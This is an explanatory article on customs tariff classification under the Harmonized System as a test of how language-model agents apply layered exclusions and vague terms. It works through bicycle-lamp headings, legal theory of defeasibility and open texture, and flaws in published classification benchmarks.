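# Testing whether language-model agents can apply layered rules with exceptions and vague wording

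## How a customs tariff sorts goods

A customs tariff is a numbered list of categories that covers everything a country imports and sets a rate of duty for each category. To find the rate for a product, an importer or customs officer must place it in exactly one category, and written rules govern the many cases where several seem to fit. The rules are layered, with broad categories divided into narrower ones and notes that move goods from one category to another, and some of the wording requires judgement. Researchers have therefore begun to use the tariff to test whether AI systems can apply rules to facts, which is a different skill from finding or reciting them.

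Most countries base their tariffs on the Harmonized System (HS), a framework maintained by the World Customs Organization, an intergovernmental body in Brussels. According to the organization's introduction, *What is the Harmonized System (HS)?*, more than 200 countries and economies use the system, and it covers over 98% of world merchandise trade. The HS has more than 5,000 groups of goods, each with a six-digit code.

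Governments use the code to set the duty, and also for trade statistics, quotas, internal taxes, rules of origin and the monitoring of controlled goods. *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) also lists anti-dumping levies and export controls on goods with military uses. An importer who gets the code wrong may face a later duty bill, a held shipment or a civil penalty.

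### One shirt, from chapter to national code

An HS code runs from general to specific. The first two digits give the chapter, the first four the heading, and all six the subheading. Countries may then add digits of their own, so long as the new categories stay within the scope of the six-digit one. In the United States, as USITC's *About Harmonized Tariff Schedule (HTS)* explains, eight digits fix the rate of duty and the last two serve only statistics. (USITC is the US International Trade Commission, which publishes the schedule.)

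Take a man's plain white dress shirt of woven cotton. Its path through the US schedule, as Wove's *Men's (340)*, a software vendor's copy of the schedule, sets it out, has five steps:

| Level | Code | Wording | Fact that matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapter | 62 | Apparel and clothing accessories, not knitted or crocheted | The cloth is woven |
| Heading | 6205 | Men's or boys' shirts | It is a shirt, for a man |
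| Subheading | 6205.20 | Of cotton | The fibre is cotton |
| US rate line | 6205.20.20 | Other | It is not a certified hand-loomed or folklore product |
| US statistical line | 6205.20.20.26 | Dress shirts: Other: Men's | It is a dress shirt in ordinary yarn of one colour |

The fourth step determines the duty rate. HTS Hub's *Harmonized Tariff Schedule* (2026), a copy of the April 2026 revision, lists a general rate of 19.7% for the "Other" line, plus 7.5 percentage points for shirts from China. The adjacent line, for hand-loomed and folklore shirts, has a rate of 8.7%, according to Base's copy of the schedule.

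A small change in a product can change its classification. In *Information for ruling 600012589* (2025), HMRC, the UK tax and customs authority, placed a man's woven polyester polo shirt in subheading 6205.30, which covers shirts of man-made fibres. Sixteen months later, an importer asked HMRC to classify a man's woven cotton shirt with a hoodie stitched on so that the two could not be separated. In *Information for ruling 600016119* (2026), HMRC placed that garment outside the shirt heading, in 6211, which covers tracksuits, ski suits, swimwear and "other garments".

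### The six General Rules of Interpretation

Classifiers apply the headings and notes according to six ordered rules, the General Rules of Interpretation (GRIs), which are part of the international convention behind the HS. The account below follows the World Customs Organization's *General rules for the interpretation of the harmonized system*, which contains each rule with official commentary. The examples also come from that document, except those for GRI 3(c), GRI 4 and GRI 6.

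1. The terms of the headings, together with the section and chapter notes, determine the classification. Titles of sections and chapters have no legal force. Example: live horses go to heading 01.01 on its wording alone.
2. (a) A heading for an article also covers the article unfinished or in pieces, provided that an unfinished one already has the essential character of the finished one. Example: a bicycle without saddle and tyres counts as a bicycle. (b) A heading for a material, or for goods of a material, also covers mixtures and goods that consist only partly of it. Example: heading 45.03, articles of natural cork, can take in an article that is part cork.
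3. When goods fit two or more headings at first sight, classifiers try three tests in order. (a) They prefer the most specific description: electric shavers go to the heading that names them (85.10) and not to the one for domestic appliances (85.09). (b) Failing that, they go by the component that gives the goods their essential character: a boxed spaghetti meal with cheese and tomato sauce goes with the uncooked spaghetti (19.02). (c) Failing that, they take the heading that comes last in numerical order: between 42.02 and 63.07, if both merited equal consideration, 63.07.
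4. Goods that the first three rules cannot place go with the goods they most resemble. Example: an invention that no heading describes would go with the nearest existing product.
5. (a) Fitted, durable cases go with the article they hold, when sellers normally supply them together: a violin case goes with its violin, but a silver caddy full of tea does not go with the tea. (b) Ordinary packing goes with its contents. Containers clearly suited to repeated use, such as steel cylinders for compressed gas, need not.
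6. The same rules apply again among the subheadings of a heading, and classifiers may compare only subheadings at the same level. Example: for the shirt, "of cotton" competes with "of man-made fibres", and neither competes with "dress shirts" further down.

In practice, Zhang and colleagues report, GRIs 1, 3(a), 3(b) and 6 carry most of the weight.

GRI 2(b) extends a heading for goods of one material to goods made partly of that material. An article of wood and plastic therefore fits both a heading for wooden goods and a heading for plastic goods. GRI 3 then decides between them, though GRI 2(b) is easy to misread as making that choice. Heading 15.03 covers lard oil only if it is not mixed, so GRI 2(b) cannot extend it to mixtures. The rule also does not extend a heading to goods that have lost the character the heading describes because of what the maker added.

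GRI 3 applies only when goods fit at least two headings at first sight and neither the headings nor the legal notes settle which one to use. For example, an old painting could fit both a heading for works of art and heading 97.06, for antiques. A note to Chapter 97 gives priority to the art headings, so GRI 3 does not apply.

The specificity test in GRI 3 cannot decide between headings that each describe only part of the materials in a mixed or composite article, or only some of the items in a retail set. Such headings count as equally specific, even if one is more precise. The essential-character test then applies, but only to mixtures, composite goods and retail sets. A retail set must contain at least two articles from different headings, serve one need or activity, and be ready for sale to the end user without repacking. Six fondue forks are not a set because they all belong to the same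 heading. Under the official commentary, a box with a jar of instant coffee, a ceramic cup and a saucer is not a set either, so each item is classified separately.

According to the commentary, an article's essential character may come from the nature of a material, its bulk, quantity, weight or value, or its role in the use of the goods. The deciding factor varies from one kind of goods to another, and the commentary doesn't specify how much each factor should count. Two competent people can therefore follow the rules in the right order up to this point and then disagree.

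Under GRI 6, a classifier first chooses among the broadest subheadings of a heading, using their texts alone, and only then reads the subdivisions of the one chosen. A subdivision of any other subheading is irrelevant, even if its wording fits the goods perfectly. This rule is easy to break when a search tool returns lines from all over the schedule.

### Legal notes, Explanatory Notes and "other"

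Legal notes appear at the start of sections and chapters, and sometimes attach to subheadings. They are as binding as the headings. Zhang and colleagues sort their clauses into three types: inclusions, exclusions that send goods elsewhere, and priorities between categories. The Chapter 62 notes in the U.S. Census Bureau's *2008 Schedule B* (2008), for example, exclude most knitted articles and send worn clothing to heading 6309 and surgical belts to heading 9021. Another note treats a garment that closes left over right at the front as a man's or boy's, unless its cut "clearly indicates" the other sex (U.S. Census Bureau, *Articles of Apparel and Clothing Accessories, Not Knitted or Crocheted*). A garment that classifiers cannot identify either way goes under the headings for women and girls.

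A priority clause can overturn the obvious classification. Zhang and colleagues give the example of 1.75 mm plastic filament made of polylactic acid. Under the notes to Chapter 39, form takes priority over polymer, so the filament belongs in heading 39.16 with other plastic monofilaments. A reader who looked only at the material would choose the subheading for polylactic acid instead.

Unlike the section and chapter notes, the Explanatory Notes are not binding. They are a five-volume commentary by the World Customs Organization, which describes them as the official interpretation of the HS. The entry *general rules of the Harmonized System* in Sõnaveeb, an Estonian language portal, lists the binding elements as the general rules, the section and chapter notes, the code numbers and the texts of the classification, and describes the Explanatory Notes as merely useful. Officials still rely heavily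 on them, and both HMRC rulings above cite them.

The HS has to place every product in trade, including products invented after it was drafted, which is why the IMF calls it a "closed system". It does this largely through residual categories, the lines that read "Other". An ordinary product may pass through several of them. In an older ruling on a man's cotton shirt, U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) described the final category as "other: other: other: other: men's".

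In a tariff, "other" means whatever the neighbouring lines leave over, so a classifier has to read those lines first, and adding a new line narrows what "other" covers. On 1 July 2026 the United States split its single line for Brussels sprouts into "Certified organic" and "Other", as USITC's *484(f) Committee Changes to the HTS and Schedule B* (2026) records. Conventional sprouts moved into a residual category that day, although the sprouts themselves had not changed.

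### Rulings, and rulings that no longer hold

An importer who is unsure of a product's code can ask the customs authority for a ruling, which describes the product, names the code and usually gives reasons. U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) publishes its rulings in a searchable database, the *CBP Customs Rulings Online Search System (CROSS)*. These rulings are the nearest thing to worked examples for anyone classifying a similar product, but CBP states in them that the holding applies only to the specific facts and merchandise described.

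CBP also sometimes reclassifies a product that has not changed. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (STR) describes three reversals from the Customs Bulletin of 29 July 2026 in *CBP Revises Classification of Foot Warmers, Bed Frames, Medical Devices* (2026). An earlier ruling had put electric foot warmers with a polyester pocket among "other electrothermic appliances", at 2.7% duty. CBP now holds that people wear them on or about the body, which excludes them from Chapter 85, and places them among "other made-up articles" of textile, at 7%. It also moved upholstered bed frames out of wooden furniture, because frames with little or no exposed wood do not take their essential character from wood. The bed frames remained duty-free.

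Such reversals are routine. The table in International Trade Insights' *Ruling Revocations* (2026) lists spa covers, air purifiers, tuna and rice kits, and frozen pork jowls, all dated 16 December 2025. CROSS links a ruling to the later one that modified or revoked it. A reader who does not follow the link can miss that the old ruling is now wrong, because its text is still clear, official and well reasoned.

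### Agents, and why researchers use the tariff to test them

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply to text. An agent, here, is a language model that works in steps and can call tools, such as a web search or a document reader. The model writes a request, other software runs it and returns the result, and the model continues until it gives an answer. Given a product listing, an agent might note the material and the use, search the tariff for candidate headings, open the notes to their chapters, drop a candidate that a note excludes, look in CROSS for a similar product, and work down to the last digits of the code. *HSCODECOMP* (Lan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had Google Search, retrieval from the tariff rules, and a browser for CROSS.

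Agents of that kind choose their own next step, but in the workflow Zhang and colleagues built, engineers fix the sequence and the model makes a narrow decision at each stage. The model cuts about forty candidate headings to ten using the heading texts alone, then to three with the legal notes provided. They argue that the model does not need to discover the order of work because the tariff already sets it, from chapter to heading to subheading.

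Many other rules are structured like the tariff. A tax code allows a deduction for a class of expenses, excludes some of them, and then allows a few of the excluded ones under certain conditions. Benefit rules treat income and household members in much the same way, and an airline may charge for sports equipment except for "similar small items" that fit under a seat. Lan and colleagues point to law and medicine as other examples.

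The tariff has practical advantages over most of these as a test. The text is finite and public, although the World Customs Organization sells online access to the Explanatory Notes by subscription. Zhang and colleagues put the section notes, chapter notes and Explanatory Notes together at a few thousand pages at most. An experimenter can therefore give an agent the governing text and see how the agent applies it. Professionals apply the same text to more than a billion customs declarations a year, by the World Customs Organization's count, so they can say what the right answer is, and published rulings show their reasoning. Two codes are also easy to compare. The main nuisance is that the text keeps changing. The World Customs Organization updates the HS every five or six years, national schedules change more often, and in April 2026 the United States was already consulting on its schedule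 for 2028, according to MLex's *USITC requests public input on 2028 tariff code report adding major revisions* (2026).

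## How exceptions and vague words combine in one decision

A product belongs under a tariff heading if it meets the heading's description and no exclusion applies. Most exclusion clauses name another heading. To find out whether such a clause applies, a classifier must also work through that other heading, including its exclusions and vague words.

Four headings in Chapter 85, which covers electrical equipment, show the problem. The wording below follows USITC's *Electrical Machinery and Equipment and Parts Thereof*, the chapter as it stands in the 2026 US schedule. The text of heading 8539 comes from Lan and colleagues, who reproduce the chapter's headings to show why the tariff is hard for agents.

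| Heading | Description | Exclusion in the heading |
|---|---|---|
| 8512 | Electrical lighting or signalling equipment "of a kind used for cycles or motor vehicles" | Articles of 8539 |
| 8513 | Portable electric lamps "designed to function by their own source of energy" | Lighting equipment of 8512 |
| 8531 | Electric sound or visual signalling apparatus, such as bells, sirens and burglar alarms | Apparatus of 8512 or 8530 |
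| 8539 | Filament and discharge lamps, sealed beam units, arc lamps, LED light sources | None |

Heading 8512 also covers windscreen wipers and defrosters, and heading 8530 covers traffic-control equipment for railways, roads, ports and airfields. Neither fact matters for the products below.

### The headings as conditions

Let each letter stand for a fact about the product:

- G: it is lighting equipment
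- S: it is signalling equipment
- V: it is of a kind used for cycles or motor vehicles
- P: it is a portable electric lamp with its own source of energy
- L: it is one of the lamps or light sources that heading 8539 describes
- T: it belongs to heading 8530

Leaving the legal notes aside for the moment, the four conditions are:

```
8539:  L
8512:  (G or S) and V and not L
8513:  P and not (G and V and not L)
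8531:  S and not (V and not L) and not T
```

The brackets in the last two lines contain the conditions of heading 8512, because the exclusions refer to that heading. (The line for 8531 omits "G or S" because S already holds there.) The phrase "of a kind used for cycles or motor vehicles" (V) occurs only in heading 8512, but V appears in three of the four conditions. For an ordinary battery lamp, which gives light and is not itself a bulb, the condition for 8513 simplifies to "P and not V". If a customs authority starts to read V more strictly, the lamps that no longer meet it therefore move from 8512 to 8513, even though the wording of 8513 stays the same.

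The conditions also require a classifier to settle 8539 before 8512, and 8512 before 8513 or 8531. Someone who searches for "portable lamp" will go straight to 8513, which they should consider only after settling 8539 and 8512.

### Three clear cases and a hard one

A car horn is electric sound signalling apparatus, so it meets the description in heading 8531. It also satisfies heading 8512, because it is signalling equipment of a kind used for motor vehicles and is not a lamp. The US schedule has a line called "Horns" under each heading. Heading 8531 excludes goods that fall under 8512, so the car horn is classified in 8512. Its six-digit code is 8512.30, which the World Customs Organization's *Harmonized System* reserves for sound signalling equipment. The US duty on a car horn is 2.5%, while horns under 8531 enter duty-free.

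The horn could also be called a part of a car, and Section XVII covers vehicles and their parts. Chapter 85 belongs to Section XVI, and Note 1 to that section excludes articles of Section XVII, according to the Canada Border Services Agency's *Customs Tariff* (2026). A note to Section XVII, in the World Customs Organization's text, in turn excludes electrical equipment of Chapter 85 from what counts as a part or accessory. The two exclusions seem circular, but the horn could enter Section XVII only as a part, and the second note rules that out, so the horn stays in Chapter 85.

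A replacement bulb for a headlamp goes to 8539, although it too looks like a case for 8512 because it is electrical, gives light and fits only a vehicle. L holds because the bulb is a filament lamp, and heading 8539 describes filament lamps regardless of use. An LED replacement bulb also goes to 8539, because Note 11 to Chapter 85 counts both LED modules and LED lamps as light sources of that heading, distinguishing them by whether they have a cap for easy fitting.

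A battery lamp with a handlebar bracket meets the description in 8513, but it is lighting equipment of a kind used for cycles, so the exclusion places it in 8512. *The tariff classification of a bicycle light from Denmark* (1993) concerned an L-shaped lamp that ran on two C cells. According to Base's copy of the ruling, the importer proposed 8513 and pointed out that the lamp would also fit a tent pole, a pushchair or a boat. CBP chose 8512 because the design and packaging showed that the lamp was principally for handlebars.

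One example is a small LED lamp with a clip and an elastic loop. It can shine steadily or flash, and its maker sells it to both cyclists and runners. A classifier would probably start with heading 8513, for portable lamps, or 8531, for visual signals. The lamp fits both descriptions, but whether it belongs under either heading depends on V, a vague phrase in a third heading that the classifier may not have read.

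CBP has classified lamps similar to this one under different headings. In *The tariff classification of a LED "Safety" Light from China* (2007), an importer requested 8512 for a battery-powered LED light with a rubber loop and a clip, which it described as a safety light for bicycles. CBP refused, reasoning that the "universal method of mounting" suited many articles, so the design did not make the light "solely or principally used with bicycles". It chose 8531 instead. In *Request for Binding Ruling for the Skully® Skull Light* (2012), CBP classified a rubber skull with LED eyes and two straps in 8512 as a bicycle signal. In *Flexible Clip-On Lights*, it put hands-free lamps for belts, pockets, backpacks, car visors and books in 8513.

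The 2012 ruling is the most useful of these because it explains how CBP reads "of a kind used for". Under a US rule of interpretation, the phrase refers to the principal use of the product's class of goods in the United States at about the time of import, regardless of how the particular shipment is used. To identify the class, CBP applied factors that an American court had set out in 1976: physical characteristics, buyers' expectations, channels of trade, the environment of sale, use in the same manner as other goods of the class, whether that use makes economic sense, and recognition in the trade. The straps were too small for anything thicker than a handlebar. The skull came with a pad for the seat post, its instructions showed only bicycles, and shops sold it beside other bicycle lights. CBP conceded that the skull would also fit a backpack strap, but saw little use for it there.

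Those facts are enough to distinguish the skull from the 2007 light, but they don't settle how to classify the lamp for cyclists and runners. Its clip fits a belt as easily as a seat post, and sports shops may stock it in both departments. The courts treat the factors as indicative and don't weight them. The Explanatory Note to 8512, which CBP quotes in the same ruling, describes equipment "specialised for use on cycles or motor vehicles", and a lamp sold for two sports is hardly specialised. Yet cyclists do use lamps of this kind, so it qualifies on a loose reading of the heading's words. A country without the American rule about principal use could reasonably decide differently.

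At least four outcomes are possible in the US schedule, because the classifier must also decide whether the lamp is for seeing or for being seen:

| Of a kind used for cycles? | Main role | Code | General duty, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Lighting | 8512.10.20 | Free |
| Yes | Signalling | 8512.10.40 | 2.7% |
| No | Lighting | 8513.10.40 | 3.5% |
| No | Signalling | 8531.80.90 | Free |

The third line assumes that the lamp is not a flashlight, which would pay 12.5%.

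Heading 8513 excludes only the *lighting* equipment of 8512, so a portable lamp that serves purely as a bicycle signal would, read literally, escape the exclusion and fit both 8512 and 8513. CBP did not address this in 2012 and treated both 8513 and 8531 as excluding anything in 8512. The Explanatory Note to 8513, in customnews.pk's *Portable electric lamps designed to function by their own source of energy* (2019), is slightly broader than the heading because it excludes "lighting equipment for motor vehicles or cycles" whether or not 8512 ultimately covers it. The note doesn't mention signals either.

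Zhang and colleagues argue that language models fail at classification mainly because the text they are given lacks the right part of the tariff, rather than because they reason too little. That is plausible for the horn and the bulb, since anyone who has read all four headings will classify them correctly. It is much less plausible for the clip-on lamp, whose classification is still doubtful after one has read everything.

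### Exceptions outside the heading

An exclusion clause inside a heading is easy to see, but many exclusions are in the notes. Note 1 to Section XVI lists sixteen. The wording of heading 8513 doesn't refer to any of them, yet one excludes a lamp from the whole section if it counts as a toy of Chapter 95. Several entries name the heading where the excluded goods belong, while others require more work to find it. Under the Canada Border Services Agency's text, for example, certain interchangeable tools belong in whichever chapter covers the material of their working part. The Chapter 85 note on electrically warmed clothing, which decided the case of the foot warmers, doesn't specify where the excluded goods belong.

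An exclusion removes goods from one place, whereas a priority rule puts them in a particular heading ahead of others that could cover them, and those other headings need not mention the rule. Under Note 12 to Chapter 85, headings 8541 and 8542, which cover semiconductor devices and integrated circuits, take precedence over every other heading except, in some cases, 8523. A bare light-emitting diode (LED) therefore goes to 8541 even if a factory will solder it into a bicycle lamp. With added components for power supply or control, it can become an LED module of 8539. A finished bicycle lamp containing that module belongs in 8512. Heading 8512 mentions 8539 but not 8541, so a classifier looking only at that heading would not see that 8541 could apply.

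Some exceptions have exceptions of their own. Note 2 to Chapter 85 provides that headings 8501 to 8504 do not apply to goods described in 8512 or any of four other headings. A bicycle dynamo is an electric generator, ordinarily classified under 8501, but the Explanatory Note to 8512 lists dynamos that run on a bicycle's tyre or rim. Note 2 therefore moves the dynamo to 8512. The next sentence of Note 2 makes an exception for metal tank mercury arc rectifiers, which remain in 8504. A reader who applies the first sentence correctly but misses the second will misclassify these rectifiers.

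Residual categories cover only what other categories don't, sometimes across a whole chapter. Heading 8543, for example, covers electrical machines with individual functions that are "not specified or included elsewhere in this Chapter". Choosing it requires ruling out every other heading in the chapter that might fit, so overlooking one that does fit makes the answer wrong.

The order of the rules can also make a vague question unnecessary. Under Note 2 to Section XVI, machine parts that are goods of a heading in Chapter 84 or 85 go to that heading "in all cases", apart from some listed headings. Only for the remaining parts does the classifier ask whether they are suitable "solely or principally" for a particular machine, and the rest go to residual headings. Lan and colleagues reproduce a 2003 ruling on gearboxes imported exclusively for one model of turbine. CBP agreed that they looked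 like turbine parts, but heading 8483 covers gearboxes by name, so their exclusive use made no difference. An agent that focused on the word "exclusively" would have tried to answer the "solely or principally" question unnecessarily.

### What sort of judgement a vague word needs

The vague qualifiers in these texts differ in what a classifier would need to know to apply them. Some are matters of degree. The Explanatory Note to 8513 mentions the "light weight" of portable lamps, and a Canadian note defines "mechanically operated" goods by a "more or less complex combination of moving and stationary parts". Drafters can remove this kind of vagueness by setting a numerical limit. Note 4 to Chapter 85 limits certain domestic machines to 20 kg, so a classifier can apply the limit by weighing the machine.

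Similarity is harder to quantify. Chapter 85 excludes electrically warmed blankets, bed pads, foot-muffs "or the like", and the first subheading of 8531 covers burglar or fire alarms "and similar apparatus". The wording doesn't specify which features of the examples matter. A device that warns a parent when a baby stops moving sounds an alert, as a burglar alarm does, but it detects something different, and the phrase "and similar apparatus" alone doesn't settle whether the shared feature is enough.

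The clip-on lamp is difficult because the rules depend on purpose. "Of a kind used for", "solely or principally" and "designed to" all concern use, but they require different evidence. An engineer can often tell from a drawing what a product was designed to do. But the principal use of a class of goods depends on how people buy and use them, which even a full physical description may not cover.

Some rules require weighing a product's features because the outcome depends on which matters most, even when it is clear that the product has them all. The familiar example is "essential character" in GRI 3(b), and Note 3 to Section XVI uses "principal function" for machines that combine several functions. In *The tariff classification of bicycle signaling equipment from China* (2021), CBP considered bicycle lights with steady and flashing modes. The importer wanted all of them in the lighting subheading.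 CBP found the two modes equally important, so neither gave the lights their essential character, and it chose the subheading that came last in numerical order, which was the one for signalling. Choosing the last subheading is mechanical, but the finding that the modes were equally important is open to dispute. One of the lights had a double lens to light the road ahead and a sharp cut-off to avoid dazzling oncoming traffic, which suggests that it was mainly a headlight. CBP used the signalling subheading again in *The tariff classification of bicycle accessories from Taiwan* (2025), where the goods included a rear safety light.

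Lan and colleagues offer weak statistical evidence that the tariff's boundaries are vague. They converted the titles and notes of its chapters and sections into vectors with a sentence-embedding model, which places texts of similar meaning close together. In a two-dimensional projection of these vectors, many chapters lay nearer to the centre of a neighbouring section than to the centre of their own. But the projection distorts distances, and provisions can share vocabulary without creating doubt about a case. Headings 8512 and 8531 share most of their key words, yet it is still clear which one covers a car horn. The overlap is better evidence that a search tool will return the wrong provisions.

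### Defeasible reasoning and open texture

Reasoning is defeasible when a new fact can bring in an exception and overturn a conclusion that was reasonable on the facts already known. H. L. A. Hart, the English legal philosopher, took the word from property law in *The Ascription of Responsibility and Rights* (1949). His main example was contract. Certain conditions are normally enough for a valid contract, but fraud, duress and other defences can defeat it, so a statement of the conditions is incomplete without the word "unless".

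In standard deductive logic, whatever follows from a set of premises still follows when more are added, so adding a premise never requires withdrawing a conclusion. Raymond Reiter's *A Logic for Default Reasoning* (1980) is a classic attempt to formalize reasoning that allows such withdrawals. Reiter's default rules permit a conclusion so long as a stated assumption is consistent with everything else the reasoner accepts. For example, a classifier told only that an article is an electric horn may provisionally conclude that it belongs under heading 8531. After learning that it is a car horn, the classifier withdraws that conclusion and chooses 8512.

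A logic program, a set of if-then rules that a computer can run, works well for this part of the tariff. The four conditions earlier are almost a program already. Once someone supplies true or false for each letter, the computer can apply the exclusions, and the exclusions inside them, the same way every time. It can also identify cases that still fit two headings and need the GRIs. Circular references need special care, as the notes on vehicle parts suggest, but a programmer can usually remove the circularity by stating more precisely what each note excludes.

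The program cannot determine V, whether the clip-on lamp is of a kind used for cycles. Many logic programs treat "not V" as true when they fail to prove V. If nobody has entered a value, such a program will treat the lamp as not of a kind used for cycles and return 8513 and 8531. A programmer could get an answer by defining V as "more than half of buyers use it on a bicycle", but that threshold would come from the programmer rather than the tariff.

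In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart called this remaining difficulty the "open texture" of rules, a term he adapted from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann. General words have plain cases, on which competent speakers agree, and other cases with reasons on both sides. Hart's example was a rule against taking vehicles into a park. A motor car is plainly a vehicle, but an electric toy car may or may not be. He thought the problem arises because rule-makers cannot foresee every combination of facts and have not decided what they would want in the cases they failed to foresee. Further rules about interpretation reduce the doubt but do not remove it, because they also use general words. The American test of principal use fits this account closely, because it settles the case of the skull but not that of the lamp for cyclists and runners.

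Hart concluded that officials have some discretion in such cases. Ronald Dworkin, his best-known critic, replied that a judge in a hard case is still looking for the answer that best fits the law as a whole, and that there usually is one. The disagreement matters to anyone who marks classifications as right or wrong. If Hart is right, a ruling on the clip-on lamp creates an answer that did not exist before, whereas on Dworkin's view the ruling could be mistaken when it is made.

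In the lamp example, both difficulties occur in the same line. The exclusion in 8513 is defeasible, and the condition that triggers it has an open texture. An agent could handle exclusions correctly and still misjudge V, or it could know what counts as bicycle equipment and not notice that 8513 depends on it. Zhang and colleagues describe a failure similar to the second. Language models prompted for a code in one go tended to get one aspect of a product right, usually its material and sometimes its function, and wrote a fluent justification that ignored the priority rules on the other aspects.

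### How errors add up over several steps

Suppose that classifying the clip-on lamp takes five steps, all of which must be right for the final code to be right: rule out heading 8539, decide whether the lamp is of a kind used for cycles, decide between lighting and signalling, choose the subheading, and choose the national line. If a classifier gets each step right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, the chance of a correct code is *p*⁵. That comes to 77% when each step is 95% reliable, and 59% when each is 90% reliable. To reach 95% overall, the classifier would need about 99% at each step. If one step requires a hard judgement that the classifier gets right only 60% of the time, the chance of a correct code is 49%, even with the other four steps at 95%.

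Steps are independent if success at one doesn't change the chance of success at another. This is doubtful for tariff classification, because a classifier who misreads the listing may go wrong at several steps, while a plain product may be easy at every step. Five steps with 90% accuracy each give 59% overall accuracy if they are independent. Without independence, overall accuracy could be anywhere from 50%, if no two errors fall on the same product, to 90%, if the errors at every step fall on the same products.

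Multiplying the step accuracies still gives the exact share of cases correct at every step if each figure is a conditional accuracy, measured only on cases that were correct at all earlier steps. Lan and colleagues report conditional accuracies for the levels of the code, but these levels are not the same as steps of reasoning, and one heading may involve three or four decisions.

The calculation also leaves out cases where a wrong step leads to the right code. CBP reached the signalling subheading for the 2021 bicycle lights by finding a tie, but a classifier who decided that flashing was their essential character would have reached it too. Zhang and colleagues warn that in automated classification, too, a model can give the correct code while citing a rule that does not support it.

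## Choosing the test cases and fixing the rule text

A test of rule application needs products whose codes depend on the rules under study. The bicycle lamps above are suitable, but a random sample from an online shop might include nothing like them. A test builder can take cases from product listings or published rulings, or write new ones. The choice affects how closely the test resembles ordinary work, whether a model may already have seen the answers, and whether anyone can tell which rule determined a product's code.

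### Product listings

Lan and colleagues at Alibaba built the HSCodeComp benchmark from 632 listings on a large e-commerce platform. For each listing, an agent gets the title, the seller's list of attributes, the platform's category, the price and a photograph, and must return a ten-digit US tariff code. They deliberately left the clutter in the listings. For example, the title of a listing for a handheld game console gives two model names and three storage sizes, and also calls the console a video player. Its attributes include a measurement unit of "100000015". The benchmark's answer is in Chapter 95, with toys and games, but a careless reader of the title could choose heading 8521, which covers video players.

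A product listing contains roughly the information that someone who classifies parcels for online sellers has to work with, which is the main reason to use listings as test cases. The drawback is that a wrong code may come from misreading the listing rather than the tariff. A listing can also omit a fact needed to classify the product. If a shirt's seller doesn't say whether the cloth is knitted or woven, the chapter can't be determined from the rules, although the photograph sometimes shows which it is.

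Lan and colleagues sampled listings according to sales volume and category statistics, then discarded any that had the same platform category and ten-digit code as one already chosen. The sample covers 27 chapters, 151 headings and 352 ten-digit codes. Jewellery and related goods (Chapter 71) account for 81 items, electrical goods (Chapter 85) for 60 and plastics (Chapter 39) for 55. Nothing comes from a chapter below 33, so there is no food, fuel or basic chemicals. Lan and colleagues say the sample closely mirrors real trade, but this overstates the match, because the sample covers only what one platform sells to consumers and the filter removes many of the repeats that make up real sales.

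They also write that the benchmark is "not intentionally enriched for tricky or dispute-prone items", citing the fact that 72.73% of the codes occur only once. The statement may well be true, but this fact doesn't support it, because a code's frequency doesn't show whether its items are tricky or disputed. The figure is also a share of codes rather than of product listings. The 256 codes that occur once cover 41% of the listings, while the 13 most frequent codes cover 27%.

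Lan and colleagues do not report how many of the 632 HSCodeComp cases depend on an exclusion clause or a vague phrase. If few do, an agent could score well without handling either. An agent could also score badly for unrelated reasons.

Listings do carry less risk of leakage, where a model gets the answer without working it out. In their October 2025 preprint, Lan and colleagues criticize earlier tariff benchmarks for using public rulings, which a model may have read in training. Their annotators very rarely found a ruling related to the preprint's listings. But the preprint links to the full dataset online, so any model trained since then may have seen HSCodeComp's answers, and an agent with web search might find them.

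### Published rulings

Rulings usually give reasons, so a test builder can see which clause decided the case. They also tend to involve doubtful products, because importers seldom pay a lawyer to ask about something as easy to classify as a plain cotton shirt. Rulings therefore test exclusions and vague phrases more often than listings do, but they are less useful for measuring everyday accuracy.

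The largest public set of this kind comes from Yuvraj and Devarakonda (2025), in *ATLAS*. They collected 18,731 rulings from CROSS, covering 2,992 ten-digit codes. They set aside 200 for testing and 200 for validation, and used 18,254 to train a model of their own. (Those figures add up to 18,654, and the paper doesn't account for the other 77.)

The 2025 preprint of the paper describes the test cases as a random sample, but in the workshop version of February 2026, Yuvraj and Devarakonda describe a sample stratified across varied chapters, such as 84, 85 and 90, to reflect the ambiguity of real rulings. The reported scores are identical, so both versions presumably use the same 200 cases. The discrepancy matters because a sample weighted towards machinery and instruments would probably be harder than a random one. The workshop version also shows that the whole dataset covers only 22 chapters,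 which include knitted clothing, with 3,445 rulings, but not woven clothing.

*Benchmarking Harmonized Tariff Schedule Classification Models* (Judy, 2024) is an earlier and much smaller test, now mainly of historical interest. It drew 100 rulings at random from 215,474 and compared four commercial or official tools on the 103 products those rulings described. Tarifflo's tool got 91 ten-digit codes right, Avalara's service 82 and Zonos's tool 45. A prototype from the World Customs Organization (WCO) got 13 six-digit codes right. Human professionals with AI assistance did most of the work for Avalara's entry, and they took days or weeks.

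Judy's contact address is at Tarifflo, which is one reason for caution. A stronger reason is that Tarifflo's tool looks up and cites past rulings. Every test product came from a ruling, and Judy describes no step to keep the tool from finding the ruling that contained the answer.

### How a ruling gives away its answer

Blocking the source ruling is necessary but not enough, because the product description can also reveal the answer. The gearbox ruling that Lan and colleagues reproduce gives the tariff code near the top of the letter, where it is easy to spot and delete. Further down, CBP concludes from the importer's account that the gearboxes are essentially "fixed ratio speed changers", which is also the wording of the tariff line it chose. A summary that kept this phrase would let an agent find the tariff line by matching words instead of working out how to classify the gearboxes.

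The choice of facts can leak the answer too. In the skull-light ruling, CBP mentioned the size of the straps because it helped show that the light was for bicycles, but a seller might never have mentioned it. Someone who writes a description after reading the decision will tend to keep the facts that supported it and drop the rest, so much of the work of picking out the relevant facts is already done for the agent.

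Both problems could affect the *ATLAS* data. Yuvraj and Devarakonda had GPT-4o-mini write the product descriptions from a prompt that included the correct code and the full text of the ruling. Judy used GPT-4o in a similar way. Neither paper reports checking whether the descriptions contained wording from the answer.

Summarizing can also lose the fact that decides the case. One of Yuvraj and Devarakonda's test cases is partially processed silicon wafers for making semiconductors. The reference answer is heading 3818, for chemical elements *doped* for use in electronics, meaning that the maker has added small amounts of another element. They fault Gemini 2.5 Pro for ignoring the doping, but the description as printed doesn't mention any. A model could therefore get this right only by guessing or by having learned what such wafers usually are.

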